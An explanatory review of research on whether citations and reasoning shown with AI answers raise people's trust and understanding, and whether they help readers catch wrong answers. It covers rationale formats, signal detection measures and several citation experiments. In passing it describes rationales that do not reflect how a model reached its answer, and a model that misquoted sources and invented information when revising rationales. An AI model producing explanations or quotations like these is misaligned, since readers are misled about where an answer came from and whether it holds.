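# Do cited sources and detailed reasoning raise people's trust in and understanding of correct AI answers?

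## What do attribution, reasoning and warranted trust mean?

Chatbots and AI search tools mostly run on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from huge amounts of it. Their answers are sometimes wrong, and a wrong answer can read as smoothly as a right one. Many systems therefore support their answers with a quotation, a link to a source, or an account of the reasoning. Researchers have run experiments to find out whether such support makes people trust an answer more, helps them understand it, and helps them notice when it is wrong. Any one of these effects can occur without the others.

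In *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on how people use automated machines, Lee and See mention the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Suppose someone asks an AI system whether the crew trusted the ship's navigation system too much or too little. The AI could give the right answer in four ways, which differ in the support they give for it.

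| Form | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| Bare | Too much. |
| With a quotation | Too much. "An automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene." |
| With reasoning | Too much. The navigation system was faulty. A crew that doubted it would have checked the ship's position some other way and corrected the course. This crew did neither for a whole day. |
| With both | Too much. The source reports that "an automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene". A crew that doubted the system would have checked the ship's position some other way and corrected the course. |

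Readers who see only the quotation get the facts, but it doesn't mention trust, so they have to draw the conclusion themselves. If they see only the reasoning, they get the conclusion but have to accept the facts behind it without being able to check them. With both, they can check the facts and the inference, though they have more to read.

### Attributions

An attribution is a pointer from a statement in an answer to the text that should support it. Researchers use several terms for this technique. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, surveyed 134 papers on it and found that in 75% the stated aim was to "cite" evidence, in 62% to "attribute" it and in 13% to "quote" it, with some papers using more than one term. How far readers must go to find the evidence matters more to them than which term is used.

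The source text can appear on the same screen as the answer. The user may have pasted in a document, or the system may display the passage it found, and the attribution then marks the relevant lines. Checking the Royal Majesty quotation against such a passage takes seconds. A link to an outside page takes more work because the reader must open the page, find the right place and decide whether it supports the claim. The search can be long, since 43% of the papers in the survey pointed to whole documents and only 12% to single sentences.

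Links also differ in when the system added them, which the reader usually cannot see. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes systems that write the answer and its citations together from systems that draft the answer first and then add or check citations. The second kind of system might answer "too much" from its training and only then look for a page that agrees. The page may still be good evidence, so the order need not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the answer is true. It does matter to a reader who takes the link as a sign of where the answer came from, because the model would have drafted the same words if no such page existed.

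### Rationales, and why a convincing one may not be faithful

A rationale is text shown with an answer that explains why the answer is right or how the system reached it. It can be a reasoning trace, a summary of a trace, or a post-hoc explanation. A reasoning trace is the intermediate text that some language models, called reasoning models, write before they give a final answer. Products often show users only a summary of the trace. A post-hoc explanation is a justification that a chatbot writes after it has answered, for example when the user asks "why?" These texts can look alike on screen, but a post-hoc explanation, unlike a trace, cannot have influenced the answer.

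A rationale is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. An unfaithful rationale can still be accurate to the source, meaning that it reports the source correctly. The last answer in the table quotes Lee and See correctly, and would do so even if the model had settled on "too much" because its training data contained the Royal Majesty as a stock example of overtrust. In that case the rationale would be unfaithful, because the argument about checking the ship's position would have played no part in producing the answer.

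Readers cannot see this difference, because they judge a rationale by whether it is coherent, fits the source and resembles the way a sensible person would argue. Faithfulness depends on how the text relates to the computation behind it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) calls faithfulness extremely difficult for users, and even developers, to evaluate, especially without access to the model's internals. Some participants in that study had noticed the problem. One said that ChatGPT's explanations describe "how a normal person would reach the answer", and another said that its developers had trained it to give answers that look like explanations because users would find those most useful. A third regarded a citation as an explanation, which suggests that people distinguish attribution from rationale less sharply than researchers do.

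*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2021) gives two conditions for trust based on a model's reasoning. The user must understand the model's true reasoning process, and that process must match what the user already expects good reasoning to look like. A fluent rationale that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer matches those expectations without helping the user understand the real process, and the user can't easily tell. Such a rationale can still be useful, because if its facts are true and its steps follow, the conclusion holds however the model reached it. But it gives the user no basis for predicting how the model will handle the next question.

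### Trust and reliance, felt and tested understanding

Lee and See define trust as the "attitude that an agent will help achieve ..." where the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable, and they treat reliance as behaviour. In their account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow, so trust and reliance can diverge at several points. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, argue that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. For example, a lawyer who rates her trust in an answer at six out of seven may still look it up because a mistake would be expensive, while a student with a midnight deadline may paste an answer he rates at three into his essay.

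Reported trust is how much people say they trust an AI, usually on a rating scale, while reliance is how they use its answers, usually measured by whether they adopt them. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that trust ratings do not necessarily show whether people rely on an AI when they should. A result in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) suggests why. Participants rated how closely they related to the AI, on a scale that included questions about trust. Their scores correlated with the accuracy of their decisions (r = 0.26) and almost as strongly with overreliance, meaning adopting the AI's wrong answers (r = 0.22).

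Jacovi and colleagues argue that trust exists only where the user risks something, so an experiment that simply asks people whether they trust a model on a trivial task doesn't measure trust. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, and half of the studies reported as a limitation that the tasks had little to do with their participants' expertise or stakes. Trust ratings from such studies are probably closer to first impressions than to the trust of someone who has to act on an answer.

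Reported understanding, a person's own sense of having understood, likewise differs from tested understanding, which is what the person can do when someone checks. A fair test of whether a reader understood the Royal Majesty answer would be a new case, such as the paper mills Lee and See also mention, where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit. A reader who has grasped the reasoning should be able to say that these operators trusted the controllers too little, but one who merely found the explanation clear may not.

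Ratings are much easier to collect than test results, and they are the main measure in some neighbouring fields. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, cite a review of 16 AI literacy scales, only three of which measured performance. The study of contrastive explanations collected both ratings and test results, and found no correlation between how competent people felt and how much they had learned.

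### Warranted and induced trust

More trust in a system is an improvement only if the system deserves it. Lee and See call trust well calibrated when its level matches what the system can do, and overtrust when it exceeds that. They use "resolution" for how finely a person's trust separates more capable from less capable performance. They add that trust can reflect a system's long-run average or its moment-to-moment changes in performance. This difference matters for AI answers because a reader who knows that a chatbot is right 80% of the time, and is 80% confident in every answer, can be well calibrated on average without knowing which answers are wrong.

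Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing the model's real ability would change the trust. In their example, a user trusts a model because it has a polished interface. Well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models, but this user would go on trusting the model if its predictions got worse. The researchers propose measuring trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

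Under this definition, people can trust a good system for bad reasons. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) points out that appropriate trust need not be warranted. The user who trusts an excellent model because of its polished interface avoids harm by luck.

The definition concerns whole models, but it also applies to single answers. Jacovi and colleagues argue that trusting a model to be correct means having access to the patterns that distinguish its correct cases from its incorrect ones. Warranted trust in an answer therefore rests on something that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Induced trust comes from a feature of the answer that raises trust whether or not the answer is right. The same quotation can produce either kind. The trust is warranted if the reader compares the quotation with the claim and would have doubted the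 answer had they not matched, but induced if any sentence in quotation marks would have had the same effect. An experimenter can tell the two apart by replacing right answers with wrong ones, keeping the same style of support, and checking whether trust falls.

Schemmer and colleagues (2022), in *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?*, apply the same idea to behaviour. They define appropriate reliance as telling right advice from wrong case by case, then following the right advice and rejecting the wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues that the field's current definition of appropriate reliance lacks a formal statistical grounding and can lead to contradictions. It proposes separating how often people follow the AI from how well they distinguish right advice from wrong.

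### Acceptance rates and sensitivity

The simplest way to distinguish warranted from unwarranted trust is to measure acceptance separately for right and wrong answers. The acceptance rate is the share of answers that people judge correct or adopt. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that past research often measures reliance on desirable and undesirable outputs separately. Overall accuracy combines the two rates into the share of all answers that people judge correctly, by accepting right ones and rejecting wrong ones.

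Sensitivity is how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, apart from their general readiness to say "correct". The usual measure comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a signal from noise:

d′ = z(acceptance of right answers) − z(acceptance of wrong answers)

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A reader who accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a d′ of 0, regardless of how trusting that reader is. A second measure, c, is minus the average of the two z values and measures the reader's general readiness to accept answers. It is negative when the reader leans towards accepting and positive when the reader leans towards rejecting. Peh and colleagues treat overreliance in these terms, as a threshold for acceptance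 that is too lenient.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied the measures to ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions. It counted only cases where the AI contradicted the person's own judgment, since someone who agrees with an answer they already held has not relied on the AI. People switched to the AI's answer in 34% of cases when it was right and about 20% when it was wrong. They therefore distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones, but only weakly, and they usually kept their own answers. People who ask a chatbot a question often have no prior answer, and the natural measure is then how often they accept the chatbot's answer.

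Suppose that an AI system gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. Without a citation or rationale, readers accept 70% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. They judge 66 answers correctly, accepting 56 right ones and rejecting 10 wrong ones. A designer tries two cues, each some sort of citation or rationale. Cue A raises both acceptance rates by ten percentage points. Cue B raises acceptance of right answers by ten points but lowers acceptance of wrong ones by ten.

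| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judged correctly, out of 100 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 70% | 50% | 66 | 0.52 |
| Cue A | 80% | 60% | 72 | 0.59 |
| Cue B | 80% | 40% | 76 | 1.09 |

Both cues improve accuracy, but only Cue B clearly improves discrimination. Under Cue A, the gap between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers stays at 20 points, and the slight rise in d′ comes from the shape of the normal curve. Cue A makes readers more willing to accept answers, with c falling from −0.26 to −0.55. Readers adopt 12 wrong answers under Cue A and 8 under Cue B, compared with 10 before.

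Cue A still adds six correct judgments because most of the answers are right. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that a change to a system can improve decisions solely by making people follow more of its advice. Their formula for people who cannot tell right advice from wrong implies that, with an AI that is right 80% of the time, every ten extra points of acceptance add six points of accuracy. A reader who accepted every answer without reading it would score 80, more than readers with Cue B. Cue A's benefit disappears when the AI is less accurate. If only 50 of the 100 answers were right, readers would judge 60 correctly without a cue, 60 with Cue A and 70 with Cue B. If only 20 were right, Cue A would lower the score from 54 to 48, while Cue B would raise it to 64.

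If an experiment showed people only correct answers, acceptance would rise from 70% to 80% under either cue, and the experimenter could not tell Cue A from Cue B. Trust ratings collected only for correct answers have the same limitation. *What if you said that differently?* (2023) compared five explanation formats and reports how trustworthy people found them when the answers were correct. A format that works like Cue A could do as well in that comparison as one that works like Cue B.

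## What did readers say when five explanation formats were compared on correct answers?

Malaviya, Lee, Roth and Yatskar of the University of Pennsylvania compared the formats in *What if you said that differently?*, posted in 2023 and published in 2024. They ran two user studies of AI answers to questions about short passages. In Study 1, participants saw wrong answers and wrote feedback to correct the rationales behind them. In Study 2, participants saw only right answers and rated how well each rationale helped them understand and trust the model. The researchers conclude in their abstract that formats with quotations and in-depth reasoning "significantly enhance user-reported understanding and trust". Participants rated such formats highest on one set of questions, but the pattern was less clear on the other. Nobody in Study 2 rated an answer without a rationale, so the researchers could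 not measure whether any format raised trust above what the answer alone would earn.

### A system that answers from its own rationale

The system that produced the answers worked in two steps. First, a language model read a passage and a question and wrote a rationale. Then the same model answered the question from the rationale alone, without seeing the passage again. If X is the passage and question, R the rationale and Y the answer, the probability of getting a particular rationale and answer is

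P(Y, R | X) = P(R | X) × P(Y | R)

The first factor describes writing the rationale, and the second describes answering the question. R includes the question but not the passage, so information from the passage can reach the answer only through the rationale.

Malaviya and colleagues chose this design to make the rationales more faithful. A model that sees the whole passage may write a rationale that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer, whereas a model that sees only the rationale has little else to base its answer on. Eisenstein, Andor and colleagues (2022) described an earlier system of this kind in *Honest Students from Untrusted Teachers*. They called it "honest" because it had to discard the rest of the passage before answering. To test whether the model was still drawing on its training data, they replaced names in the passages, such as Winston Churchill with Patti Smith, and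 changed the correct answers to match. A score for word overlap with the correct answer fell by only three to four points, which suggests that the model relied mainly on the passage.

Malaviya and colleagues report no such check on their own model. Their results show that the rationale affected the answer, because the same model got between 54% and 69% of one set of questions right depending on the format. But the design constrains only the second step. In the first step the model has access to everything, so it could choose an answer and then write a rationale that leads to it. Although the model was instructed not to answer directly, one of the paper's example rationales ends with the answer, so the second step only has to copy it.

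The model was gpt-3.5-turbo, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for one version. The rationales are therefore historical examples, and current models would probably make fewer and different mistakes.

### Five rationales for the same answer

One example, which Eisenstein and colleagues had also used, comes from a passage about the Phoenician god Eshmun. The goddess Astarte sees the young Eshmun hunting and pursues him until he dies, and then "the grieving goddess" revives him. To answer the question of who revived Eshmun, a reader has to work out that the grieving goddess is Astarte. The table gives a shortened version of each rationale.

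| Format | Rationale, shortened | Gives attribution | Exposes reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markup-and-mask | "The grieving goddess [Astarte] revived Eshmun" | Yes | No |
| Annotated report | "Eshmun, a young man from Beirut …": Astarte saw Eshmun in the woods. "The grieving goddess revived Eshmun": Astarte was the grieving goddess. | Yes | Yes |
| Procedural | 1. Extract the relevant sentences. 2. Locate who revived Eshmun: "The grieving goddess". 3. Disambiguate "The grieving goddess": Astarte. | Yes | Yes |
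| Subquestions | Who saw Eshmun's beauty and set off the events that led to his death? Astarte. Can the passage connect her with the goddess who revived him? … | No | Yes |
| Decision tree | Does the text mention a deity who grieved for Eshmun? If yes, is that deity Astarte? If yes, the answer is Astarte. If no, the text doesn't give the name. | No | Yes |

Markup-and-mask adds bracketed notes (the markup) so that a quoted sentence makes sense on its own, then hides the rest of the passage (the mask). In the system that Eisenstein and colleagues built, adding the notes raised the share of exactly right answers from 52% to 68% on Quoref, a set of questions that often depend on whom or what a phrase refers to. A model that read the whole passage got 80%, so the two-step design was still less accurate.

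The researchers also classified the formats by whether they set out reasoning in sequence and whether they contain free text in the model's own words. Every format except markup-and-mask is sequential. The annotated report, the subquestions and the decision tree also contain free text, while the procedural format is limited to a few predefined operations.

### What participants preferred

Study 2 used questions from Quoref and from PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, such as whether vitamin D deficiency is related to a particular joint disorder. The researchers used only questions that the system had answered correctly with all five formats. Forty people rated the Quoref rationales, and 44 healthcare workers rated the PubMedQA ones. All had at least a bachelor's degree.

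Participants rated how much each rationale helped them understand the model's reasoning process ("very beneficial", "a bit beneficial" or "not beneficial at all"). They also rated how likely they would be to trust the model's answer if it came with that rationale ("very likely", "a bit likely", "a bit unlikely" or "not likely at all"). After seeing all the formats, they rated the importance of attribution, depth of reasoning, sequential reasoning, strictness and conciseness from 1 to 5, on scales preset to 3.

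Participants rated the annotated report and the procedural format highest for both understanding and trust on Quoref, and the annotated report and the subquestions highest for both on PubMedQA. The researchers chart these ratings but give no figures in the text. Participants rated attribution and depth of reasoning as the most important of the five properties, and depth mattered especially to the healthcare workers.

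Study 2 shows what people preferred when they compared these formats on correct answers. The annotated report did well with both groups, and people said they valued quotations and detailed reasoning. These findings can help a designer who has already decided to show a rationale and has to choose its layout.

The ratings cover only reported understanding and trust, since participants didn't take a test or have to act on an answer. They may also have known that the answers were correct, since the appendix lists a "Generated Correct Answer" among what they saw.

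### Did any format increase trust?

The word "significantly" in the abstract normally means that a difference is unlikely to be due to chance, according to a statistical test. The paper contains no such test of the Study 2 ratings. Its only significance tests compare how often the system answered correctly after feedback in Study 1, and they use a threshold of p < 0.1, looser than the usual 0.05.

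The claim also became more specific between versions. *Pachinko* (2023), the first version, says in its abstract that "certain formats" significantly enhance understanding and trust. In the published abstract, the researchers say that formats with attributions and in-depth reasoning do so, although the number of participants and the described results are the same. In their conclusion section, they more cautiously call some formats, such as the annotated report, "more favorable".

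Comparing the formats with each other would still not show whether any of them increased trust, because "enhance" implies a comparison with an answer that has no rationale. All five formats could have raised trust, or some could have lowered it by making a simple answer look complicated. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) included a condition without explanations. Its 213 participants worked with a system that optimises a task by trial and error. They trusted the system more with an explanation than without one, but trust did not differ significantly between visual, rule-based and verbal explanations, so comparing only those three formats would have missed the effect.

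How participants encountered the rationales may also have affected the result. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to judge news headlines that a language model had suggested, with various explanations or none. Participants' trust did not differ significantly between types of response when they rated responses one at a time, but when they ranked them against each other, they preferred ones with an explanation to one in which the model merely claimed to have thought carefully. Study 2 collected ratings rather than rankings, but its participants saw all five formats and could compare them. Chatbot users usually see only one format, so a preference that emerges from comparison may have little effect on their trust.

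### Were quotations and depth the reason?

Malaviya and colleagues interpret the ratings to mean that a rationale should give enough insight into the model's reasoning and include attributions. The Quoref results fit this well, since the two preferred formats do both. The PubMedQA results fit less well, because subquestions were among the best formats there without attributions, while the procedural format, which quotes the passage and shows the model's reasoning, was not among them.

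The formats differ in several ways at once, so we can't isolate the effect of any single property from the ratings. The researchers classified the formats by attribution, exposed reasoning, sequence and free text, but these four properties don't account for the results either. Subquestions and decision trees are classified the same way on all four, yet the healthcare workers put only the subquestions among the best.

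Length and wording are plausible reasons. In one PubMedQA example, about whether an antibacterial hydrogel on implants reduces bacterial growth, the markup-and-mask rationale is a single quoted sentence, while the subquestions rationale has five questions with full answers. The procedural version uses labels such as "Disambiguate-plan-entity", which look like computer code and would probably put off a nurse or doctor. The decision tree includes branches that turned out not to apply, which readers still have to work through.

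The same example suggests that the formats with and without attribution weren't clearly distinct. One subquestion answer repeats, almost word for word, the abstract's finding that the hydrogel released all the antibacterial compounds within 96 hours. The answer has no quotation marks, but a participant with the abstract on the screen could easily have found the sentence. The good ratings for subquestions therefore don't show that readers can do without a link to the source. To find out what quotation itself adds, the researchers would have had to show some participants the same rationale with the quotations removed or paraphrased.

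The direct ratings of importance avoid this problem because participants judged attribution itself. Malaviya and colleagues conclude from these ratings that quotations are "essential to users". However, both question sets ask about a given passage, which makes a quotation an obvious form of evidence, and people may care less about sources elsewhere. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) asked 21 crowd workers which of two AI answers they trusted more and why. Participants often based their choice on sources for factual questions but tended to dismiss them for questions of taste or opinion, with one writing that "sources are not needed for subjective questions". The importance ratings are also weak evidence of what people do, since someone can value quotations without reading them.

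### What happened when the answers were wrong

Malaviya and colleagues did include wrong answers, but used them to collect feedback on the rationales. Study 1 covered 98 Quoref questions and 111 PubMedQA questions that the system had got wrong with every format. Participants saw the correct answer and explained what was wrong with each rationale and how to fix it, without giving the answer away. The model then revised the rationale and answered again.

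The table compares the formats' popularity in Study 2 with their accuracy. The "before feedback" columns cover all the questions in each set, and the "after feedback" columns cover only the questions in Study 1, where every answer was wrong at first.

| Format | Among the highest rated on | Right before feedback, Quoref | Right before feedback, PubMedQA | Right after feedback, Quoref | Right after feedback, PubMedQA |
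|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markup-and-mask | Neither | 57% | 62% | 30% | 15% |
| Annotated report | Both | 60% | 70% | 38% | 20% |
| Procedural | Quoref | 66% | 68% | 39% | 9% |
| Subquestions | PubMedQA | 54% | 69% | 37% | 14% |
| Decision tree | Neither | 69% | 47% | 38% | 17% |

Participants found it easiest to give feedback on markup-and-mask rationales, perhaps because missing information is easy to point out. But on Quoref, this format led to the fewest right answers after revision. On PubMedQA, the model incorporated the feedback in 71% of these rationales, more than for any other format, but answered only 15% of the questions correctly.

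Feedback also led the model to make new errors. When it revised rationales that contained quotations, it sometimes misquoted the passage and invented information, even in some cases where the new answer was right. Readers who assumed the quoted words came from the source would have been misled.

On PubMedQA, the two formats that participants in Study 2 preferred were also the two that most often led to right answers. This was not true on Quoref, where the decision tree was the most accurate format, with 69% of answers right, but participants preferred the annotated report, with 60%. Someone who trusted annotated reports more than decision trees would have put more trust in the format that was wrong more often. Participants could not have noticed this, because every answer they saw was right.

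The study used only questions that all five formats got right, which also made the material unusually easy. By these measures, the least accurate format got 54% of Quoref questions and 47% of PubMedQA questions right, so questions that all five got right make up at most those shares. Neither study used the mix of right and wrong answers that people see in ordinary use.

One question from Study 1 shows why that mixture matters. It asked for the first name of a person whose son was a bachelor diplomat. The annotated report quoted the passage and commented on the quotation, as it would for a right answer, but identified the son instead of the parent. Trust ratings on cases like this could have shown whether participants noticed the mismatch with the question.

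A correct answer can come with a faulty rationale. In the hydrogel example, the annotated report quotes the finding that about 80% of the coating was still on the implant after insertion. The model's comment that the coating "remained intact" overstates this. Study 2 participants could have trusted a correct answer partly because of a comment like this, and this would not have been visible in their ratings.

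Łajewska and Balog did include worse answers, along with a stage without explanations. Participants preferred the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons before they saw explanations and in 165 afterwards. However, the explanations described the weaker answers' faults, for example that a response had "no traceable origin". If a system could label its own poor answers this reliably, readers would have little to work out. The weaker answers were also not necessarily false, since some were only incomplete or lacked a source.

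Eisenstein and colleagues came closer to the missing test with an experiment on markup-and-mask. They asked people to judge whether their systems' answers to 470 Quoref questions were correct, and half of those answers were wrong. Each participant worked with only one version of the passages, either plain, with the key text highlighted, or with both the highlighting and the bracketed notes.

Participants who saw only the passage took a median of 322 seconds to answer a set of five questions. Highlighting saved about 21 seconds, and highlighting with notes saved about 36. Both versions also made people more accurate. The researchers estimated that someone who would otherwise judge 70% of the answers correctly would reach about 75% with highlighting alone and 73% with highlighting and notes. The difference between the two versions was not statistically significant. Because half of the answers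 were wrong, people could not have become more accurate just by accepting more of them. This suggests that the highlighting helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, though only a little.

Markup-and-mask was not among the preferred formats in Study 2, so a format that readers like less can still help them judge answers. Eisenstein and colleagues did not test the other four formats, so the annotated report might have helped more. Other researchers have since tested highlighted reasoning on wrong answers, but the Study 2 ratings don't show whether the formats people trusted most would also help them find mistakes.

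## Do citations make people trust an answer more?

Malaviya and colleagues had no group that saw answers without support. Two randomised experiments from spring 2024 included such a group, and in both, people reported slightly more trust in answers with citations. The researchers also say that bad citations raise trust, but their evidence for this is weaker than their abstracts suggest.

### One citation did about as much as five

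In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) recruited 303 people online and let each of them ask ten questions on any topic. ChatGPT, using GPT-4, wrote the answers, and the researchers' website cut them to three sentences. Roughly a third of the participants saw no citations, a third saw one per answer and a third saw five. After each answer, participants rated their trust on a slider from 1 to 10.

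The website added citations after the answer was finished, by searching Google for the answer's text and attaching the top results. A "valid" link was therefore one that Google ranked as relevant, and nobody checked that the page supported the answer. For 87 of the 197 participants who saw citations, the website replaced these links with random ones from other participants' questions. Each citation appeared as a numeral in brackets, and participants saw the web address only if they moved the mouse over it.

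Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Trust was significantly higher in both groups with citations than in the group without, but those two groups did not differ significantly from each other. Ding and colleagues had expected five citations to raise trust more than one, and they suggest that a single well-chosen source may be enough. The hidden addresses could also explain the result, since readers learn little more from five numerals than from one. Cited answers also took slightly longer to appear because of the search, and some participants may have taken the delay as a sign of care.

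In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) used a much larger sample of 4,927 participants, who broadly matched the US adult population in age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers registered their design and analysis in advance. Everyone read the same nine answers, word for word, from what is now Google's AI Overviews, the AI summaries above search results. The questions included whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines.

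Li and Aral randomly divided the participants into six groups of about 800. One group saw the plain AI answers, and another saw the same text presented as an ordinary search result that no AI had written. The other four groups saw AI answers with one addition:

- clickable references
- colours marking how certain each statement was
- the percentage of users who had supposedly found the answer helpful
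- an introduction to how the system worked

The trust score was the average of five ratings from 1 to 7, for how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy the answer seemed. References raised it by 0.09 points, and raised people's willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.12. The introduction to the system did not significantly change either.

An increase of 0.09 is about 1.5% of the scale's range. Ding and colleagues found increases of 4% to 5% of their scale's range. But their tests treated all 3,040 ratings as independent, although each participant gave about ten, which makes differences look more certain than they are. Li and Aral's main analysis has a similar weakness, but they also ran a stricter test, reshuffling people between groups 500 times to see how often chance alone would produce such a difference. The effect of references on trust remained significant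 (p = 0.03).

Small effects can still matter for a product that many people use. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) found in *The Rise of AI Search* that Google's AI Overviews expanded from 7 countries in 2024 to 229 in 2025.

Marking uncertainty lowered trust by more than references raised it. Li and Aral coloured statements green if they had a valid reference and orange if conflicting evidence was found online, and trust fell by 0.16 points. Among these highlighted answers, those with only orange marks scored 0.34 points lower than those with both colours. Li and Aral write in their abstract that highlighting reduces trust whether the AI's confidence is high or low, but no participants saw answers with only green marks. The two figures together suggest that answers with both colours scored close to unmarked ones, and that answers with only orange marks accounted for most of the drop. Some of that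 drop was probably warranted, because the orange statements were in dispute.

### Do people trust an answer less when its citations are bad?

Ding and colleagues state in their abstract that the increase in trust "held true even when the citations were random". *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, the version published by the AI conference AAAI, repeats the sentence. Li and Aral make a similar claim about incorrect and invented references. The table shows the comparisons behind both claims.

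| Study | Comparison | Difference in trust | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues (1 to 10) | Valid links against no citation | +0.39 | Yes |
| | Random links against valid links | −0.27 | Yes |
| | Random links against no citation | +0.13 | No test reported |
| | Random links that the participant checked, against no citation | −0.18 | No |
| Li and Aral (1 to 7) | References against none | +0.09 | Yes |
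| | One faulty link against all valid | −0.02 | No |

The claim about random citations depends on the third row, which is the sum of the two above it. Ding and colleagues don't report whether that sum differs from zero. It may also be too low. Cited answers scored 0.41 points higher than uncited ones on average, but the first two rows imply a gap of only 0.28 for the same mixture of valid and random links. The rows are adjusted for demographics, which may explain the discrepancy. The only direct test compared uncited answers with answers whose random links participants had checked, and it found no difference.

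The experiment's design supports the claim better than these tests do. Participants checked citations, by moving the mouse over a numeral, in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any. In the other 90%, random citations looked the same as valid ones, so if valid citations raised trust in those answers, random ones must have too.

But that makes it hard to explain why people trusted answers with random links less overall than answers with valid ones. If the difference came only from the tenth of answers that people checked, trust in those answers would have to differ by almost three points. Checked answers with random links averaged 7.55, so checked answers with valid links would have had to average more than 10, the top of the scale. Ding and colleagues also tested whether people trusted later answers less after finding an irrelevant link, and found no such drop. The difference may be due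 to which people happened to be in each group, so the experiment is weak evidence that relevance matters to readers.

To test faulty references, Li and Aral replaced only one link in an answer, using a broken link for five of the questions and an irrelevant page for two. Participants spent the most time on their first answer, but those whose first answer contained a faulty link trusted that answer no less. This suggests that people overlook one bad link in an otherwise sound answer. They might have trusted an answer less if all its references had been invented.

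The inflation question, one of two that the researchers left out of this comparison, is more informative. Google's answer about how governments fight inflation wrongly included measures against deflation, such as cutting taxes, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Li and Aral did not correct the answer. Inflation was still one of only three topics on which references significantly increased trust, even though the answer was partly wrong and the cited article was visibly about the wrong subject.

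Do, Dugan and colleagues (2024), in *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions*, attached citations to false statements that the source contradicted. They showed 104 employees of a technology company an answer about Beyoncé's films, with the relevant Wikipedia paragraph beside it. About half of the answer was wrong. For example, it dated *The Fighting Temptations* to 2002, but the reference number led to a sentence that gives 2003. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust in the system that wrote the answer rose from 2.63 without citations to 3.40 with reference numbers, and to 3.23 with highlights in the source instead.

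These increases are far larger than Li and Aral's, but the order of the versions may have inflated them. Everyone rated the plain version first, then six versions that used colours or scores to point out the errors, and finally the two with citations. By then they knew what was wrong with the answer, and they may have rated the system higher for having extra features. The versions that pointed out errors also raised trust, to between 3.21 and 3.62.

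People's choices between answers also suggest that they pay little attention to whether citations are relevant. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed users' preferences between AI search answers and found that they favoured answers with more citations. The association was almost as strong for citations that were irrelevant to the claim (0.27) as for those that supported it (0.29), and there was no significant association for citations that contradicted the claim. The study did not assign citations at random, so answers with more citations may have been better in other ways.

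Users in these data preferred more citations, while participants in the experiment by Ding and colleagues did not trust answers with five citations more than answers with one. As with the headlines that Sharma and colleagues tested, the preference may appear only when people compare answers side by side. The variety of sources may also matter more than their number. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that people favour answers with more diverse citations, and that language models acting as judges favour them more strongly, by 5 to 8 percentage points. A higher total number of citations made two of the four models less likely to prefer an answer and had no significant effect on the other two.

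### On which topics do citations matter?

Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, showed 402 people pairs of sentences from Wikipedia and asked which of the two should have a citation. People chose medical sentences more often than those from any of the seven other categories, from 57% of the time against jargon to 76% against vague statements. They also chose sentences containing numbers 62% of the time, but sentences with personal names only 52%, barely more than chance. Wikipedia's editors had flagged faults in all the sentences. The fault in the medical ones was a missing source, which may have made them look especially in need of a citation.

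People who want citations don't necessarily trust an answer more when it has them. In Li and Aral's experiment, references raised trust in answers about inflation, civilian oversight of the police and jobs replaced by AI. They had no significant effect on trust in answers about gun control, immigration, taxes, climate change, or the two topics closest to medicine, vaccines and universal healthcare. These results have no obvious pattern. A simple division between facts and opinions doesn't explain them, because references raised trust on police oversight, which is politically contested, but not on vaccines, even though vaccine schedules are mostly a matter of fact.

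Łajewska and Balog nevertheless conclude from their participants' comments that source attribution had the strongest effect on trust, but only in factual or technical contexts. Their counts don't quite match this conclusion. A list of supporting passages moved participants from the worse answer to the better one in 23 of 100 cases, compared with 27 for links from individual statements to sources and 19 for notes on what an answer had left out. They also tested each kind of explanation on its own ten questions, and the questions for the notes were more often matters of taste, such as which Marvel film is best. The effect of the topic is therefore mixed up with the effect of the explanation. Six of the 21 participants also supplied 60% of the judgments.

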